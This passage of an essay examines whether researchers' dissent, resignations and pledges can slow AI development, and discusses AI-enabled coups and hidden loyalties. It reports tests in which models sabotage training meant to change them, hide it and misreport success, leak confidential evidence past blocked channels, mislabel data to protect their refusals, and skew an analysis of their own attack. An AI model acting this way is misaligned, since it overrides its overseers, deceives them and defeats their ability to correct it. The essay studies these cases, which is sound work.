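The strongest threat staff can make is to stop working, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. That threat weakens as AI takes over the work. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

If people do 80 percent of a project's research and half of them walk out, the project loses 40 percent of its labor. If people do only 20 percent of the research, the same walkout removes 10 percent, and more computing power might make up for the loss. This arithmetic assumes that AI work can substitute for human work. If the remaining human tasks are ones that AI does badly, such as deciding which results to trust, the few people who do them could still stop the project. But a director needs to keep only those few people content, and can choose them for their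 loyalty.

Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI might remove that check by doing these people's jobs. The report describes three dangers: AI workers loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into a system, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities for a handful of people.

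None of these requires misalignment in the usual sense, because the system could be doing just what the person in charge wants. The report is therefore also relevant to the question of who would possess the technology. When a director says that it is better for "us" to have it, the director might turn out to be the only one who does. Researchers would be well placed to notice a hidden loyalty, unless AI systems had written and checked the code.

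Automation also reduces the number of people who know enough to object. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all in that time, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI services to analyze them. The resulting analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, contained mistakes and often favored the agents being studied. It was produced by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. If experienced outsiders with wide access had to rely on AI to find out what other AI had done, an engineer inside a project would have trouble proving that something was wrong.

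Workers still had some of their leverage in 2026. After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training and moved staff to security and safety because it still needed people for that work, which it said took substantial engineering effort.

### Systems that refuse or report

AI systems that take over people's work might also take over some of their dissent. Davidson and his coauthors recommend that developers build systems that refuse to help with a coup. A system that refused illegal orders could restore some of the check that human workers once provided, and current systems have sometimes objected in tests.

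Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included the company's first detailed alignment assessment. In some tests, Opus 4 had instructions to act boldly and discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. It often locked them out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in simulated workplaces, including fictional AI laboratories. In one scenario, a team wants to give a model training that would stop it from saying it withdraws its consent. The AI agent assisting the team has objected, and the project leader has overruled it. In the agent's role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it reported success and confessed only when questioned directly. Most other models interfered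 at least occasionally but told the team, and only one hid it, in a single run.

Another scenario is closer to the case of the engineer with the broken treaty. Claude Opus 4.5, playing an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, finds evidence that the company is about to exaggerate a model's safety. It tells managers, who tell it to drop the subject. After the release it tries to email outside auditors, but the system blocks the message. It then gives the evidence to a frightened junior researcher and helps her word a post to researchers at other companies so that it looks like an innocent question. This kind of coaching is hard to count automatically, so Lynch and colleagues counted only cases where a model itself sent confidential information outside, which happened in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models.

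These rates should not be used to rank models, since the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures. In 12 of its 20 runs of the training scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test.

Some readers may sympathize with the assistant that exposed a false safety claim, but developers are wary of such behavior for several reasons. The system may have misunderstood the situation, as Claude evidently had when it sent the false murder tip, and an accusation is hard to take back. Someone could plant false evidence to make the system leak secrets. Every copy of a model may also make the same mistake, while human whistleblowers make different ones.

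Developers also cannot easily tell whether a system is disobeying for good reasons or bad ones. Gemini interfered to protect another model's ability to object, but the team would have trusted a false result. AI supervisors may not catch such disobedience. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label records in which Claude had refused an instruction, for example to help with mass surveillance. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time when told that the correct one would help train such refusals out of future models, compared with 16.7 percent when told it would have the opposite effect.

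OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models both favor open refusal over secret resistance or unauthorized reporting. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's rule that a model must not act "as an enforcer of laws or morality". Under these rules, an AI system can do the equivalent of objecting internally or resigning, but it cannot expose the project. This seems sensible while nobody can reliably check a system's judgment, but it leaves exposure to people, who may by then know less about the project.

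Refusal by an AI system is also easier to overcome than refusal by a person, because a director can retrain the model or switch to another one. The replacement argument therefore applies almost perfectly to software. But if every copy refuses the same order, the effect is like a strike by the whole staff until somebody changes the model. How much protection such a refusal gives depends on who is allowed to make that change, which in a national project would probably be the government.

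Autonomy weakens the case for building, because a country has less reason to be first to build a system it may not be able to control. It also weakens the dissenter's bargaining power, because the project needs her less. Both effects are likely to grow as AI systems do more of the research. There will be more evidence of how the systems behave unsupervised, but a director will lose less by ignoring the people who point to it. A researcher who wants to use her bargaining power may have to do so early, while the evidence is weaker than she would like.

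## What safety-minded researchers say and do

In 2026 many AI researchers spoke up early, and a few also acted. Their choices are a rough test of the argument "if we don't, they will", since the people who most fear losing control of AI have the best reason to reject that argument. All of them worked for companies, so the test applies to a national AI project only by analogy.

### People who fear AI and build it

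Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan reports that Coxon thought staff at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Their reasoning is the careful-developer argument, which depends on C3, the premise that the developer is more careful than the others who might build the technology first.

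Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, gave a similar account, speaking only for himself. He wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The fear is a reason in favor of building, but commercial pressure only explains why companies continue, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributes. Marks also wrote that senior employees are more worried than junior ones. If so, the people in charge keep building despite being aware of the danger.

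The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. In a detailed explanation of his choice, he said he thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He also thought that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits did not justify the risk. The only good reason he saw for anyone to try to build it was that someone else might do it anyway.

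Carlsmith would prefer an enforced worldwide halt until researchers understand the problem far better, and he thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, but he would consider working there even if it didn't, provided his own work helped. He took the job because he hoped his presence would change something, so he is not using the replacement argument.

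Before joining, he also partly followed the precaution of writing down what would make him leave. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he said that losing the freedom to write publicly would be a strong reason to go. A secret national project would take away that freedom from his first day. He was less specific about what news about other developers would make him leave. He accepted shares in the company after publicly weighing the conflict of interest against what the money could do for charities, his family and his own freedom.

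All these accounts come from people who took the job. Someone who feared AI and found the careful-developer argument unconvincing would probably never have applied to Anthropic, or would have left, as Coxon did. The argument's popularity among Anthropic's staff is therefore weak evidence for it.

### Whether other developers want to slow down

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025, has a different defense. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he did not understand why people call the AI race a coordination problem. In a coordination problem, everyone wants to go slowly and goes fast only to keep up. Karnofsky thinks too many developers don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind running them. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, its competitors would be delighted, because they would be more likely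 to win and could recruit more easily.

Karnofsky then imagined that everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He thought progress would slow a little for lack of talent, but the unworried people who remained would soon attract the investment. On balance he expected the result to be worse. This is the replacement argument applied to a whole movement, with less scrupulous replacements. It also lets him answer the question "what if everyone did that?", because he says little would change even if everyone like him refused.

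This amounts to saying that *q* in the earlier inequality, the chance that the rival builds if we abstain, is close to 1 whatever we do.

Events since then count against the claim, at least for American companies. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would favor a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Altman and Musk endorsed pacing that autumn. By then, the heads of four leading American developers had said that they would like to go more slowly, or at least that the industry should.

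But these statements are weak evidence of what a company intends. A company that secretly meant to race would want its competitors to hold back, so it would say the same things as a sincere one. Karnofsky was also talking about every developer, including Chinese ones and any newcomer with enough money. He may still have been right about what the field would do, even if he was wrong about what the leading executives would say.

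Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage to its president, and Wiblin notes that nobody could regard him as independent wherever he worked. His argument could still be right, but others should check its main premise for themselves. That is hard to do because the premise is about other people's intentions.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to back an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that does AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down. They wrote that society might need the option of gaining time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure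 not to unilaterally slow".

By mid-September 1,386 people had signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever. More than 1,200 had signed by 30 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fewer than 200 more signed over the next six weeks, which included Anthropic's disclosures and Coxon's resignation. Perhaps nearly everyone willing to sign had done so right away, or the organizers had stopped asking.

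People who signed this statement accepted the argument about rivals as a description of how companies and countries behave, but rejected its unstated assumption that the two sides could not agree to hold back. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, made both points in his comment, saying that no actor would stop unilaterally and that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. This is how a player in a trust dilemma thinks, and it is consistent with continuing to work at an AI company.

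The signatories meant different things by an international effort. Sutskever wrote that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that a bad version could make things worse. Christian Ryan, a foreign national at Anthropic, thought American support was essential to "the liberties of the free world". So foreign staff may accept the American "we" as readily as anyone, though some, like Yao Shunyu, do not.

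### What signing cost

The signatories arguably risked nothing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. At Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, a junior employee may have risked more by declining to sign than by signing. Mowshowitz strongly supports the statement but attributes its success partly to careful drafting. The drafters asked for groundwork rather than immediate intervention, wrote of "pacing" where others had written of a pause or shutdown, and did not say how bad they thought things could get.

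The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics responded by accusing the companies of seeking rules that would suit them, showing off their virtue, being naive about China, and asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. Anthropic had met similar doubts in June, when it called for a coordinated way to slow or pause AI. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine, and said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

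The complaint that companies could simply stop is the weakest of these. A person can favor a higher tax without sending the government extra money. Similarly, if one company's halt would just let another take the lead, it makes sense for that company to ask for a rule that binds them all. Anthropic had argued in June, according to Fudan University, that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one. But this argument doesn't justify a company spending whatever it takes to stay ahead.

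John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In a trust dilemma, a public list of names from competing companies can give each company more reason to expect restraint from the others, even if signing required no sacrifice. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that it was striking for so many staff from different companies to agree. Signing might also cost the signatories money later, because many own shares in companies that would have to delay products if the government acted on the request.

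A signature that required little sacrifice is fair evidence of what someone thinks, but poor evidence of what she would give up for that view. The number of signatures also doesn't show how common the view is, because the signatories chose themselves and are a small fraction of their employers' staff. Some who didn't sign may have thought the text was too weak.

The statement also opposed the government more than it opposed any employer. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answers calls for a slowdown with "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His answer turns R1, the premise that the rival will build the technology if we do not, into policy. In a national AI project, people who hold this view would employ the researchers, so a researcher who signed the same text would be contradicting her own director.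 Signing would then be a real act of dissent, and probably far fewer researchers would do it.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Resigning cost Coxon more than signing a statement would have. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he had worked for four months. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he gave up his unvested Anthropic shares and also risked money at OpenAI, where he still owned shares. Unlike Yao, who went to DeepMind, he said he was leaving the industry.

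He did not dispute that the companies were in a race. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not accept this as a reason to take part himself. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", a short version of the replacement argument. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. His resignation therefore rested on a prediction, as resignations over loss of control nearly always must.

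Anthropic could surely replace Coxon, a researcher who had been there four months, but it could not undo the publicity. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) says his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited them when he promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon's refusal therefore mattered almost entirely because of the kind of side effects Glover described.

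How much the publicity changed is uncertain. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* says the resignation prompted the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, and Amodei's essay did appear four days after Coxon left. But the company was evidently planning something before then, since Fortune (2026) had quoted Anthropic on 2 September promising to say more about pacing "in the coming weeks".

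Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He said he believed the company was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed, although they apparently agreed about the size of the risk and about the race, so neither belief can explain their different choices.

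Their jobs may explain some of it. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which makes models more capable. Hubinger works on keeping models under control. Someone can accept that a careful company should be at the front and still doubt that it needs her help to go faster. A person whose work lowers the risk of losing control has a reason to stay even if she thinks the company should never have existed. But safety staff also help a company by making it look trustworthy. Carlsmith worried about giving Anthropic more credibility than it deserved, and explained himself publicly partly to avoid doing so.

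Hubinger was able to say that his employer had no plan for its central problem and keep working there. In a classified project, that information might be secret. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. Secrecy would widen the gap between their public and private statements and stop people like Hubinger from confirming it.

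### Anthropic's delay

When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little use in it. In his September essay, he recalls that the models of the time were too weak to act coherently in the world, and that slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he had come to think that studying current models could teach developers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

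Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

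Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. That step doesn't slow anything by itself, but it could make restraint visible to others, which a trust dilemma requires. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune ten days earlier that companies' temporary pauses after the summer's incidents were only a beginning, and that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He had some reason to worry, because OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face but on 28 August began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan.

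On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety work. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into better ones.

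The delay is short, but not trivial by Amodei's own estimates of companies' leads. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of that lead over China and, if "a few months" means three, nearly half of a lead over another American company. So Anthropic mainly risked its position against domestic competitors, where R2 is weakest.

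So the signatories' premise that nobody will slow down alone was a little too strong, but Amodei did not abandon the rival argument. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling a halt "infeasible and undesirable". According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answers worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways of holding China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. On this view the rival argument is a reason to stay ahead, which a country can do without going as fast as it can. Someone inside a national project could reason the same way. If the lead is six months, fear of the rival is no reason to refuse a safety test that takes six weeks. But they would need to know how long the lead was, and the project's managers might not tell them.

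There are also reasons for caution about the delay. Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks before the announcement, and a reputation for care is part of what the company sells. Better security for its models also protects its own property. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set an example of safety, that this encourages others to race, and that it could set the example from second place. Amodei's best evidence that the example works is how other companies respond when new recruits, at his request, tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward. That is plausible, but it is only his own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in.

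### The debates in November

A week before Amodei's announcement, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described sharper disagreement inside the two companies. More than two dozen sources told her that unreleased models had become very difficult to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer thought the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

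Those who want to stop training go further than the signatories did in July. The report leaves open whether they want every company to stop together or their own to stop even if others continue. Only the second would mean rejecting the rival argument.

Nobody can check how many employees "many" means, or which sources work at the companies and which only know people who do. People who talk to reporters anonymously usually want to change something, and these sources may have been more worried than their colleagues. But Hubinger and Marks had said similar things under their own names, and neither company denied that the debates were taking place.

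*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected developers or governments to increasingly reserve their most capable coding and research systems for themselves. If that happens, companies could resemble secret national projects even without a government order. Their staff would have no release to object to, and the public would know less about their work.

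Mills's sources came closer than anyone else in these events to exposing a secret, since they apparently discussed confidential matters without permission. But both companies had already published mathematical results from unreleased models, so people already knew that stronger systems existed. Coxon disclosed only his own and his colleagues' opinions, and the signatories disclosed nothing. None of them revealed a secret state project or a treaty violation, so the events of 2026 provide almost no evidence about who would do so.

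### What surveys have measured

No published survey seems to have asked researchers whether they stay because of the rival argument, because they like the work, or because of the pay. Surveys have mostly measured how much researchers fear AI. In the 2022 survey that Katja Grace described, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Many of them may still accept the rival argument, as the July signatories did.

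Field and colleagues' interviews reveal more about how researchers reason, but 25 people are too few to estimate proportions for a whole field. Company researchers took the prospect of explosive progress more seriously than academics did, perhaps because they know more or because people who expect such progress go to work for the companies. The interviewees shared a concern about the speed of progress but disagreed about how to govern it.

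The survey that comes closest to testing the rival argument covered people who work on national security, not laboratory staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organization, surveyed 111 of them, as Mauro (2026) explains in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had already reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing to maintain American leadership. By their own standard, own-side risk already outweighed the rival argument. People like them would help to run a national AI project, so a researcher who objected inside one might find more sympathy than she expected. But 111 people are a small sample, and officials who express this view in a survey may not act on it when a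 rival seems close. The survey closed before the summer's incidents, which might have raised the figure.

Staff at the leading companies are harder to reach. AIWI, a nonprofit that works for legal protection of AI employees, has surveyed them with Coventry University, but it uses the results for its own strategy and research. When AIWI contacted one company and asked its employees whether they supported internal channels for whistleblowers, the company sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* A government could block such questions altogether by classifying the names of a project's staff.

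*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a survey asking employees whether they would publicly sign any version of a pledge to stop work that binds them only if enough others join. If they would, organizers would collect signatures until there were enough for a walkout. The pledge could distinguish people who stay because others would carry on without them from people who would stay anyway, since only the first group has a reason to sign. Signers would also not have to fear acting alone.

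The pledge would be hardest to use where the argument that a rival would keep going is strongest. A walkout at American companies would not stop Chinese ones, and Chinese researchers would take greater risks by joining. In a national project, the director could also use the signatures to identify the staff most likely to refuse, months before there were enough of them to protect one another.
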